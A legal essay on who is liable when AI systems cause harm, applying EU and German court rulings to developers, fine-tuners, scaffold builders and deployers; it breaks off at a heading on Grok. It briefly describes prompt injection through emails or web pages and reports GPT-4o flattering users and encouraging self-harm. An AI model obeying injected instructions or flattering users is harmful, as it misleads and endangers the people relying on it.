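# Who answers for harm from an AI system: knowledge and control tests for model developers, fine-tuners and agent deployers

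## The AI supply chain and the two tests

When an AI system causes harm, a court or regulator may have to decide which of the companies behind it should pay or put things right. Several companies are usually involved. One trains a model, another trains it further for a special task, a third writes the software that lets it send emails or run programs, and a fourth uses the resulting system to serve its own customers.

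Legislators faced a similar problem around the turn of the century, when they had to decide whether a company that stores or transmits other people's material on the internet is responsible for it. Under the rules they wrote, the responsibility of these companies, known as online intermediaries, depends largely on what they knew and what they controlled. AI makes both harder to establish. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of companies in which nobody fully understands how the system works or controls it from end to end.

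### Who is in the chain

The developer trains the base model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The developer chooses the training data, tests the model before release and knows its failure modes better than anyone else. It knows much less about how other companies will use the model.

A fine-tuner takes an existing model and trains it further on examples of its own, perhaps legal contracts or text in a language that the developer neglected. It sees its own data and can test the result, but it seldom knows what went into the base model. Its changes can go deeper than it intends. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point to research in which fine-tuning on common and harmless datasets weakened a model's safeguards. (Guidance on the EU's AI Act uses the computing power spent on the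 extra training to judge when a fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties.)

Many fine-tuners publish their work on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that stores model files for others to download. The hub's operator can inspect the files, read the descriptions, count the downloads and remove a listing. It cannot see what people do with a model after they download it.

The scaffold builder writes the software around the model, also called a harness. A model in a scaffold that takes actions by itself is an AI agent. According to Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, this software determines which tools the agent has, which actions need a person's approval, what its passwords and access keys give it access to, and what record remains afterwards. The scaffold also affects how capable the system is. In one result that Liu reports, running the older model GPT-3.5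 in a loop of repeated attempts raised its score on a set of programming tasks from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the stronger GPT-4 scored in a single attempt. These scores measure coding ability and are not direct evidence about harm.

The deployer uses the finished system. The AI Act defines a deployer as the party that uses a system "under its authority", and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that assigns these roles in real incidents, applies the phrase to employers, public bodies and platforms that run a system on other people. An anonymous expert in the survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought the deployer was primarily responsible, because it picks the vendors, designs the flow of data and is the only party with a continuing relationship with the people affected. The expert was writing about privacy, from experience on the deployer's side. This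 argument seems weaker for a flaw in the model itself, which a deployer may be unable to find.

The user is at the end of the supply chain and gives the system a task. Users know best what they want from the system, but they may know nothing about the limitations that companies earlier in the chain have discovered. When the system is an agent, the user sets the goal and the agent works out the steps, including some that no one expected. The victim may be a third party who had no part in making or using the system.

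One company can hold several of these roles. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected public documents on about 9,700 organisations and found that the links between them form more of a network than a line. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model supplier and the deployer of a chatbot. Nearly all of the 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rely on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A flaw in one of these families can therefore affect many deployers at once, even though none of them introduced it.

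### Hosted models and downloaded weights

How other people access a model largely determines what its developer can see and change after release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of options: a developer may keep the model entirely to itself, let others send it requests through a programming interface (API), let them fine-tune it through that interface, or publish the weights for download.

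Under the API arrangements, the model stays on servers that the developer runs or rents, and every request passes through them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer can therefore monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an agent and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

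Developers have less control over a model once they publish its weights, as two OpenAI releases show. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A developer can still release a corrected version of an open model, but it helps only if people who already have copies choose to install it.

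A developer that hosts its model also has limited knowledge of how the model is used. It sees the text that enters and leaves the model, but may not know that one line was a command that erased a client's records. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes partly from a company that publishes open weights, describe such a developer's view of downstream use as narrow.

### Degrees of knowledge

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) contains the best-known version of the knowledge test. Under its hosting exemption, a service that stores users' information is not liable for it unless the service knows of the illegality and fails to act. Much therefore depends on what "knows" means, so it is useful to distinguish four grades of knowledge.

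General awareness is the weakest form of knowledge. A company knows that some people misuse its service, but not who or where. Under the Act, a host does not lose its exemption for having this awareness, or for indexing or recommending what users upload.

Constructive knowledge covers what a company should have known, given the signs and its means of finding out. Intermediary law uses a similar but narrower standard. Under Article 6 of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reprints, a host loses its protection against damages claims if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. American copyright law has a similar concept, "red flag" knowledge, which the appeal court applied in *Capitol Records v. Vimeo*. In both systems, the company must have known of such facts but has no general duty to look for them, whereas an ordinary negligence claim may rest on a failure to look.

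Actual knowledge is awareness of a specific illegal item or act. A host usually gains it from a notice, which under EU rules must be precise and substantiated enough for a diligent business to identify the content and judge whether it is illegal. Intent requires more than knowledge. In the EU, a host that deliberately collaborates with a user in illegal activity loses its exemption from liability. Since *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026, American law has required intent, not just knowledge, before a supplier is liable for contributing to a customer's copyright infringement.

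These grades suit stored material better than they suit models. An illegal video has an address that can be given in a notice. A model's harmful answer does not exist until someone asks for it, so a person notifying the developer can at most report past answers and describe a tendency to produce more. The law has not settled whether knowledge of a tendency counts as general awareness or as something stronger, and much AI liability depends on the answer.

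A knowledge test may also reward ignorance. Reed and colleagues note that a company can plausibly say it did not know if it monitors minimally, but not if it monitors rigorously. EU law removes part of this incentive. *YouTube Cyando an important ruling for platform liability part 2* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2021) explains that, in a ruling on YouTube, the EU's Court of Justice said a host does not take on an "active role" merely by searching voluntarily for illegal content. An active role means conduct that gives the host knowledge of, or control over, the information it handles. But anything the search finds still counts as knowledge, and the host must then act on it.

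### Kinds of control

Control can matter even without knowledge. Under American copyright law, a defendant is vicariously liable for another person's infringement if it profits directly from it and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The defendant need not know of the specific act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. In the EU, a host cannot use the liability exemption when the user acts under its authority or control.

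Whereas knowledge runs from weak to strong, control over an AI system comes in kinds, and different companies hold them.

| Control over | What it includes | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Training data, built-in behaviour, tests before release | Developer; fine-tuner for its own changes | Developer until release, then anyone who retrains a copy |
| A single output | Blocking or filtering one answer or action | Developer; deployer through its own filters | Whoever runs the copy |
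| Permissions | Tools, accounts, data, approvals | Scaffold builder, deployer, often the user | Scaffold builder, deployer, often the user |
| Withdrawal | Rollback, suspension, removal | Developer for the model; deployer for its service | Each holder for its own copy; a hub for its listing |

Permissions are the only kind of control that stays with the same party when a model's weights are made public, and they may matter most for agents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The developer can train the model to recognise such instructions, but the training does not always work. The damage from a successful attack depends on the tools and accounts that someone else connected to the agent. Anthropic sells models and has an interest in drawing attention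 to its customers' choices, but Liu's independent analysis of scaffolds points to a similar conclusion.

The opposite danger is that suppliers make end users manage risks they lack practical control over, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes software suppliers have sometimes done. The paper also gives cases where safeguards are better built into the model. For example, if the model doesn't prevent an agent from reproducing sensitive training data, every company downstream has to build that safeguard itself.

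*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes dividing the system into layers and making each participant liable for failures in the layer it controls. A deployer would then not be responsible for a model it cannot alter, even if a contract named it as owner of the whole system. This approach works when a failure can be traced to one layer, but not all failures can. Reed and colleagues point out that a risk can arise from the interaction of parts that different companies supplied, and appear only once the system is in use. For example, a fine-tuner may make a model slightly less cautious, with no ill effect until a scaffold builder gives that model access to a payment system.

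### Exemptions and grounds of liability

The Digital Services Act's exemptions establish only when an intermediary cannot be liable, and other EU or national law determines when it is. A host that ignores a valid notice loses the hosting exemption as a defence, but knowledge alone does not make it liable. The claimant must still prove a wrong under ordinary law, such as defamation, copyright infringement or negligence.

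American law has the same structure. *Observations on Cox v. Sony* quotes the Supreme Court's holding in *Cox* that the copyright statute's safe harbours for online services merely create "new defenses from liability". An exemption may also not apply in the first place. The European one covers information provided by users, not by the service itself, so a company whose chatbot composed the offending sentence has to explain why the exemption should apply to it.

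Knowledge and control can decide whether a defence is available, and they can also be elements of the wrong itself. The degree of knowledge or control required often differs between the two.

### Fault, strict liability and shared liability

Under fault-based liability, the claimant must show that the defendant did something blameworthy, typically by failing to take reasonable care, so what the defendant knew or could have foreseen is central. Under strict liability, the claimant need not prove fault, and a company can be liable for a defect it took every care to avoid. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to manufacturers of software and components. The manufacturer's knowledge matters much less under the directive, but control still helps to identify who the manufacturer is. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the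 law professor Ryan Calo expects US courts to stay with negligence if they regard AI as socially useful.

Liability rules also determine how several liable companies share the damages. Suppose a victim loses €100,000 and a court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the deployer, 30% to a fine-tuner and 10% to the developer, and the fine-tuner is bankrupt. If each company owes only its share, the victim recovers €70,000. Under joint and several liability, each company owes the full sum, so the victim can collect €100,000 from the developer. The developer may then reclaim €60,000 from the deployer but will probably not recover the fine-tuner's €30,000. This rule spares victims from having to work out each company's share. It also gives them a reason to sue the richest company in the chain, however small its part.

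### What a workable test has to do

Any test for dividing responsibility along this chain must identify a party who could have prevented the harm, and a court must be able to apply it.

Existing rules support the demand about prevention. The Digital Services Act generally directs requests for action against illegal content to the provider with the technical and operational ability to act on the specific item. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) likewise assigns safety tasks to whoever has the information and capability to carry them out. If a test holds a company liable for harm it could not have prevented, the victim may still receive compensation, but the company has no useful precaution to take.

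A court needs evidence to apply either test, and the companies hold much of it. The 2025 AI Agent Index found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. Asking the agent for its reasons does not supply the missing evidence, because a language model's explanation of a decision can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached it. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts can often decide fault without examining a system's inner workings. If an autonomous car runs a red light, she said, a judge may infer fault from that fact alone. This inference works well against a manufacturer that built the whole car, but when five companies each supplied part of an agent, it establishes that something went wrong without identifying whose part was responsible.

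## The EU hosting exemption: knowledge and control as separate tests

The EU adopted the hosting exemption in 2000 as Article 14 of its e-Commerce Directive, and Article 6 of the Digital Services Act keeps it in almost the same terms. A court applies it in two stages. It first decides whether the service counts as a host, which requires a neutral role. Recital 42 of the directive limits the exemption to activity of a "mere technical, automatic and passive nature", in which the provider has neither knowledge of nor control over the information. If the role is neutral, the court then decides whether the host is protected, based on what it knew and how quickly it acted.

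Prompt removal after a notice can therefore preserve a host's exemption at the second stage, but a company whose role was never neutral does not qualify at the first.

The line between neutral and active hosts comes mostly from case law. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), which concerned eBay sellers who infringed L'Oréal's trade marks, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a marketplace plays an active role if it helps to optimise the presentation of sellers' offers or promotes them, and so loses the exemption for those offers. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court treated YouTube as a service that could qualify for the exemption, even though its algorithms rank and recommend videos. *L'Oréal* and similar cases had also left hosts unsure whether they could search for illegal content without risking the exemption. *A Case Study of Judicial-Legislative Interactions* follows this problem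 into the drafting of the Digital Services Act. Article 7 of the Act now confirms the protection that the YouTube ruling gave to such searches.

In both rulings the Court used the phrase "knowledge of or control over", or a close variant, without separating the two. It was unclear whether a provider with control but no knowledge would lose the exemption.

### Coyote System

The Court's Grand Chamber, the large panel it reserves for important cases, answered that question on 16 June 2026. Its judgment covers two French disputes. In one, the Czech companies WebGroup and NKL Associates, which run pornographic websites, challenged a requirement to check visitors' ages. The hosting exemption mattered only in the other, brought by Coyote System, a French company whose navigation service collects drivers' reports of roadside checks and relays them to other drivers.

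French law allows the authorities to temporarily forbid such services to relay certain reports within a limited area. García Vidal (2026) explains in *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State* that the ban can cover reports of alcohol and drug tests and of operations to find people wanted for serious crimes. Coyote objected that the rule in effect required it to monitor everything its users sent. EU law forbids states to impose a general monitoring duty on hosts, so this argument could succeed only if Coyote was a host.

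In paragraph 110, the Court held that knowledge and control are separate grounds for losing the exemption, and either is enough on its own. Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026) quotes the central passage, under which an operator that controls stored information loses the exemption even if, because the processing is automatic, it "does not become aware of that information". Under paragraph 111, it is enough that the operator used an algorithm to set the conditions for broadcasting in advance, even if nobody at the company promoted, edited or deleted a particular message.

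Under paragraph 112, the algorithm must do more than categorise and index information. It must also determine, for the benefit of the operator or its service, whether to distribute a piece of information, on what terms and with what priority. The Court repeats this formula in its conclusion in paragraph 122 and adds that a provider with such control cannot invoke the ban on general monitoring either.

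Without a separate control test, a company could automate its service until no employee saw a message, and then rely on that ignorance. The facts of the case may also explain why the Court focused on control. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised it, noted in his CJEU opinion that the drivers' reports were not illegal in themselves. The illegality began when an operator such as Coyote relayed them in breach of an official ban, so there was no illegal upload for Coyote to know about.

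The Court left it to the French Council of State, which had referred the questions, to decide whether Coyote had this kind of control.

### Which algorithms remain neutral

A service can index users' posts without losing the hosting exemption. *Why an EU ruling about a traffic app could have major implications* (Nash, 2026) gives the examples of showing all posts by one user or everything from the past 24 hours.

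Under Recital 22 of the Digital Services Act, recommending content to users based on their profiles does not by itself prove that a host has specific knowledge that the content is illegal. This protection covers only knowledge, so if control is a separate ground for losing the exemption, a host that recommends content may still lose it.

Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment goes. Linklaters' *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* treats it as removing the defence in all but the most limited situations. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* reads it more narrowly. It argues that because the Court cited *YouTube and Cyando* without overturning it, basic recommendation remains neutral, and an operator stops being neutral only when its algorithm serves its own interest. But commercial recommendation systems nearly always serve the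 operator's interest, so this reading may protect very few of them. Nash also thinks the exemption survives, but considers "For You" feeds at risk when they promote content for the platform's commercial benefit.

It is also unclear how the ruling applies under the newer Digital Services Act. In the Irish Examiner's *EU Court of Justice ruling may have just radically changed social media*, the law professor Steve Peers points out that the Court interpreted the old directive without mentioning the Act. A platform could argue that the Act now regulates recommendation through its own detailed duties. But the Act keeps the directive's language about neutrality, knowledge and control, and even the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the ruling, doubts that the Court would have decided differently under the Act.

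### AGCOM v Google Ireland: knowledge from a review

On 16 July 2026 the Court applied the knowledge test. AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, had fined Google €750,000 over gambling promotion on five YouTube channels and ordered it to remove 630 videos. The channels offered to pay viewers of any age for footage of their own winnings. The creator belonged to YouTube's Partner Programme, through which Google shares advertising revenue.

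Before admitting a channel to the programme, Google reviews the channel's main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and their titles and descriptions, but does not watch everything. In the judgment, reprinted in full in *EuGH* (2026) on the German law-firm site kanzlei.biz, the Court held that such a review is enough to rule out a neutral role. It found that Google "could not reasonably have been unaware" that these channels were about gambling, though the Italian court must still verify the facts. A provider that knows the essential content of a user's uploads therefore loses the exemption, even without comprehensive knowledge of them or any control. This holds whether a person or a program carries out the review.

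The Court also said that a host stays neutral if it comes across an illegal video by chance, receives a report of one, or runs software to detect them. If a report ended neutrality, every notice would remove a protection meant for hosts that respond to notices. The Partner Programme was different because Google went beyond the standard checks it applied to every upload and examined particular channels to decide whether to do business with them.

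The EFF objects that the Court inferred specific knowledge of illegal content from an eligibility review. The objection is generally fair, since someone can know what a channel is about without knowing that any video on it breaks the law. It is weaker here because Italy bans almost all gambling advertising.

### Russmedia: duties outside the exemption

A host can meet every condition of the exemption and still have duties under data protection law. In August 2018, an unidentified person placed an advert on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace that falsely claimed a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed the advert within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but a higher court reversed the award because of the hosting exemption.

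On 2 December 2025 the CJEU held that the hosting exemption does not release an operator from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR places its main duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. According to *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?* (Cisse and O'Connell, 2026), the Court regarded Russmedia as a joint controller with the advertiser because Russmedia's terms reserved the right to copy, distribute and modify adverts for its own commercial purposes, and because it let people post anonymously.

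Russmedia therefore had to identify adverts containing sensitive data before they appeared. It had to check whether the advertiser was the person described and, if not, refuse the advert unless the person described had consented or another legal exception applied. It also had to take measures to stop other sites copying the adverts. An exemption that lets a host wait for a notice gives little protection against these duties. The ruling may reach well beyond marketplaces because the Court did not expressly limit its scope (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

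### The free-expression objection

In its main criticism of *Coyote*, the EFF argues that a provider should lose the hosting exemption only if it controls the content itself. Every host has some control over what its users upload, and if that were enough, hardly any service could use the exemption. In *YouTube and Cyando*, the Advocate General had referred to "intellectual control", which the EFF understands as making the content one's own. The EFF adds that legislators negotiating the Digital Services Act rejected proposals to withdraw the exemption from platforms that organise or promote user content. If platforms now fear losing it, they may screen posts in advance and remove lawful ones.

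The best reply is that the platform itself acts when it chooses an audience for a post. Connected Places' *The Algorithm, Singular*, an essay on open social networks, gives the hypothetical example of a false accusation of fraud that a recommendation feed shows to 100,000 people because angry readers keep engaging with it. The platform set up the system that spread the accusation, even though someone else wrote it. A platform that loses the exemption also keeps its ordinary defences, and Matheson lists fault, causation and illegality among the points it can still contest.

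This reply is stronger on liability than on speech. A platform facing many uncertain lawsuits has a reason to delete doubtful posts even if it would win most of the cases. It also loses the protection of the ban on general monitoring before anyone has proved fault. The critics seem to be right on this point, because a serious consequence now depends on a distinction between indexing and control that nobody can yet define precisely.

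### Looking for the host in an AI supply chain

The three judgments concern material that users posted, so applying them to AI models is an extrapolation. AI products store some information at users' request, including uploaded documents, saved conversations and fine-tuning examples. A model's answers are different because the system generates them. According to the German research network DFN (2026), liability for AI-generated content falls on whoever a court can treat as having made the statement.

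The table compares what each party stores for others with what it decides about the output before anyone uses the system.

| Party | Stored at a user's request | Conditions of output set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Customers' model files and data | Almost none |
| Developer of a hosted model | Conversations, uploads, customers' training examples | Weights, filters, usage limits |
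| Developer of published weights | Nothing in copies that others run | Weights as released |
| Fine-tuner | Usually nothing | Its changes to the weights |
| Scaffold builder | Agent memory, if it also runs the service | Standing instructions, tools, default permissions |
| Deployer | Its customers' messages and files | Task instructions, connected accounts, approvals |

The cloud company comes closest to a traditional host. A model hub has a similar claim for the files that others upload to it. The developer of a hosted model stores conversations so that users can return to them, but it influences the next answer mainly through training. It could therefore be a host for the saved conversation but not for the answer.

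This limits the effect of *Coyote*. The control test only removes the exemption, so it doesn't affect a party that never had it. Connected Places found the same problem on the network behind Bluesky, where separate companies can store posts, index them and rank them. The company that stores a post is neutral and keeps its exemption, while the company that ranks it has the kind of control the Court described but stores nothing, so it had no exemption to lose. A victim would have to sue the ranking company under national tort law, with different results from country to country. The essay's writer is not a lawyer, but a lawyer who specialises in platform regulation corrected earlier misreadings. The analysis also fits a fine-tuner or a scaffold builder that only supplies software.

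### Control by algorithm as a test for AI output

A court could instead apply the idea of control by algorithm directly to decide who answers for an AI system's output. That test would cover every developer, because training shapes how a model will respond before anyone types a question, and a commercial developer trains the model in its own interest. This is true of a model on the developer's servers and of published weights that someone else has been running for a year.

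Almost everyone else would also have control under the same idea, since the fine-tuner, the scaffold builder and the deployer each set some of the conditions in the table. If all of them have control, the test does not divide responsibility between them.

A narrower test might work better, in which a court asks who set the condition that allowed the particular harm rather than who set any conditions. Suppose an agent emails a patient's file to the wrong person. The developer's model misread the request, but the deployer had given the agent access to the medical archive and let it send messages without approval. The missing approval step would probably weigh heavily against the deployer. The answer might change if the developer had promised that the model would always stop before sending medical data.

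This version distinguishes between the parties, but it is really an inquiry into causes and needs good evidence of what went wrong. *Coyote* offers little guidance on how to conduct that inquiry because one company both collected and relayed the drivers' reports. The Court therefore did not have to compare several companies' contributions to the same result.

The judgment is more useful against a defence of ignorance. Nobody reads most of what an AI system produces, so if responsibility depended on knowledge alone, every company in the chain might escape it. The Court's reasoning suggests that a developer or deployer could not call its role neutral merely because its system ran automatically. But this removes the defence for all of them, so a court would still have to decide each company's share of responsibility.

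### Reviews of customers and uses of personal data

*AGCOM* applies more directly to at least one arrangement. A developer might run a store for chatbots that users build from their own instructions and documents, and pay the makers of popular ones a share of the revenue. If the developer examines a chatbot's purpose and content before admitting it to the revenue scheme, it probably knows the essential content of what the maker uploaded, in which case it would lose the exemption for that material. It would have a better chance of keeping the exemption if it ran only the same automated checks on every chatbot.

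This incentive is awkward because a developer might reasonably want to vet higher-risk customers more closely. The Court was considering reviews for a revenue-sharing agreement, and a later court may be more lenient towards vetting done only for safety. However, Google's review partly checked whether creators followed YouTube's rules, and that did not help Google.

Data protection law divides responsibility along the chain more finely, because it attaches duties to each use of personal data. Cisse and O'Connell note that, in earlier rulings, the Court limited a joint controller's responsibility to the processing that falls within its own role. A fine-tuner that trains a model on patient records would be responsible for that training, and a deployer whose agent searches employees' emails would be responsible for the search. The developer might share responsibility if its terms let it reuse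 customers' data to train its next model, since the rights Russmedia reserved counted against it. This approach only helps when the harm involves personal data, so it would not settle who pays when an agent places a ruinous order for machine parts.

### The ban on general monitoring

Host status also determines what a state may order a company to look for. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act prohibits any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to actively search for signs of illegal activity (reproduced in EdLaw's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring*). After *Coyote*, a provider that stores users' information has this protection only while its role is neutral.

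For an AI company, this could mean different rules for two parts of one product. If the company is a neutral host for the documents that users keep in their accounts, a state cannot make it scan all of them. But EU hosting law probably would not prevent a state from requiring a filter on every answer the company's model composes. There is a good case for this difference, because checking the company's own output intrudes less on users than reading their files. In practice, the two kinds of checking are hard to separate. For example, a filter may have to read a user's uploaded document to judge whether a summary of it is defamatory.

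Even a neutral host must obey specific orders. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), the Court allowed an order to remove posts identical or equivalent to one that a national court had found illegal. García Vidal explains that such an order is allowed only if automated tools can find the posts without the host having to assess them independently. According to the CJEU's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026), the French bans seem to meet this condition because Coyote could block the relevant reports automatically without reading drivers' messages.

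Orders about a model's output will rarely be so simple to carry out, because a chatbot can repeat a false accusation in many different wordings and someone has to decide whether each new sentence means the same as the old one. The Court limited orders against hosts so that they do not have to make that assessment. A developer that does not count as a host could not rely on the same limit, and a national court might require it to assess every answer its model gives.

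## Generated output as the provider's own act: Google's AI Overviews and Grok

When an AI system composes a false statement, the statement may count as that of the company running the system, so the company may have no exemption from liability. German courts began to test this idea in 2025. The fullest reasoning is in LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court I's judgment against Google of 28 May 2026.

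### The false overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google composes with a generative model and shows above its ordinary search results, with links to web pages. On 20 January 2026 someone searched for the name of a Munich publishing business together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests. The overview's answer was yes, the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and frequent changes of name, and advised readers what to do. A second search six days later produced a similar answer.

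The model had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about those companies, but the warning did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publishers' lawyer complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process the email and referred the lawyer to an online form, which the publishers used to complain again. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text. Google asked for more information two weeks later.

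The court granted most of the injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because they had not shown it was untrue.

### Why Google's defences failed

German law allows an injunction against a direct interferer, whose own conduct causes the harm, and against an indirect one, who contributes to it. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated search engines as indirect interferers, which need to act only after a specific notice makes them aware of an obvious violation. Google claimed the same treatment for AI Overviews, arguing that it merely displayed other people's information automatically and that the publishers' complaint had not revealed an obvious violation.

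The Munich court held that Google was a direct interferer because the overviews summarised and assessed the search results in new wording and, above all, contained claims that did not appear on any of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The court also gave three reasons for not applying the search-engine rule. First, a search engine cannot easily investigate other people's claims on the pages it lists, but Google can compare its own summary with the pages it draws on. Second, people need search engines to use the internet but can manage without AI Overviews. Third, victims might have nobody to sue if the rule applied, because the linked websites had never made the false claims and Google would have to remove only obvious violations.

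At the hearing, Google argued that users know they should not blindly trust AI-generated information and can check the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher is liable for a headline that makes sense by itself even if readers could learn the truth by reading further. The overview was a complete answer and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

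Checking an AI Overview against its linked sources may not work well anyway. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of AI Overviews' answers were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of those correct answers. So a user who finds no support for a claim cannot conclude that it is false.

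Google's last defence was that the text had disappeared after an update. The court replied that the algorithms might produce it again, and that Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on an Oxford University law blog, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the German court's theory of liability unusual. Reuters reported on 12 June that Google would appeal the ruling (*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026).

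### What remains of the knowledge test

The court held that the hosting exemption did not apply because the overview was Google's own statement. The publishers also did not have to prove what Google knew, because an injunction against an interferer does not require fault.

The court left open whether a provider's duty to check a statement arises only after someone points out that it could be illegal. It did not need to decide this, since the publishers had complained both by email and through the form. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Knowledge may therefore still trigger the duty, at a lower threshold than for a search engine. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law-firm commentary, suggests that this part of the judgment may matter more to search companies than the finding that the overview was Google's own content.

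Knowledge would also matter if the publishers claimed damages, which under the general German rule require intent or negligence. Every developer knows that its model sometimes invents facts, so it would be hard to call a company negligent for knowing that alone. A court would more likely ask what precautions the company took and how it handled complaints, and Google's record in February would not help its case.

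### The Berlin court's opposite view of control

Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court decided that Google does not control what its AI summaries contain. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor sued for trade mark infringement over AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands and linked to their sellers. Infringement requires that the defendant itself use the mark, through active conduct and with direct or indirect control over the use, as part of its own commercial communication.

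The court found that users understand the summaries as a new format for search results. In its view, Google only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. The content of each answer depended on which published information matched the query. The distributor had given no evidence that Google favoured its advertisers.

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law-firm commentary, argues that the two rulings are compatible. The Berlin answers largely repeated the search results, while the Munich overviews added false claims and advice. The legal questions also differed, since a company can make a statement about a brand without using the brand to sell anything.

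This explains the different outcomes, but the courts' reasoning still conflicts on summaries that accurately repeat a false source. The Munich court held Google responsible even for complaints that might have come from customer reviews, because the overview had reworded them. Under the Berlin court's reasoning, such a summary would probably still count as other people's content.

Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that if every generated answer counts as the provider's statement, providers will have a reason to restrict lawful content. This concern is reasonable for accurate summaries but weaker when the model invents the accusation, because then there is no other author.

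The Berlin court's finding on control is harder to defend. Google decides how the system selects sources and composes text, even if it may not choose the words of a particular answer. Two weeks later, in *Coyote System*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can control information through an algorithm it set up in advance. That ruling weakens the argument that a company does not control automatic output, although it concerned the hosting exemption and does not define trade mark use.

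### Output that the user asked for

Providers have a better argument when the user requested the illegal material. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, which the Munich Regional Court I decided on 11 November 2025, OpenAI argued that the users who entered the prompts were responsible for the results. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs.

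The court disagreed. It reasoned that the content came mainly from the models, because the prompts were simple and OpenAI ran the models and was responsible for their design and their memorisation of the lyrics. This reasoning relies on control over design, and a court could decide differently if a user needed elaborate prompts to extract a protected text.

The EU's Court of Justice is considering a similar question in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), a Hungarian press publisher's case about Google's Gemini chatbot. The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether the provider itself reproduces an article when its chatbot displays part of it in response to a user's prompt. The ruling could settle who makes the copy under EU law on press publishers' rights, but not who is liable for defamation.

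At the hearing on 10 March 2026, a judge asked whether Google acknowledged the risk that a chatbot would memorise text. Hong reports for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer accepted that statistical systems cannot completely rule this out, but saw no evidence that the model had reproduced particular articles. The answer shows that Google knew of the general risk, but does not show that it knew of any particular infringement.

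Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* dates the Advocate General's opinion to 3 November 2026, although he was due to deliver it on 3 September. The opinion does not bind the Court, and Hong expected the judgment several months after it. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, has urged the Court to be cautious because the case could also shape the rules on AI training.

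### A deployer's chatbot: Moffatt v Air Canada

A company can be held responsible for what its chatbot says even if nobody has established who built the model. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said passengers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. It linked to another page on the site, which said they could not, and the airline refused the refund.

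Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

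The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the linked page. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. The Munich court answered Google similarly, though on a different legal basis. *Moffatt* was a negligence case, so the airline's lack of care mattered, but Moffatt did not have to show that anyone at the company knew about the wrong answer.

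The amount was small and the decision does not bind other courts. Still, the deployer had the relevant control because it chose to put the chatbot on its website, knew its own fare rules and could have tested the answers against them.

### Grok's posts and images

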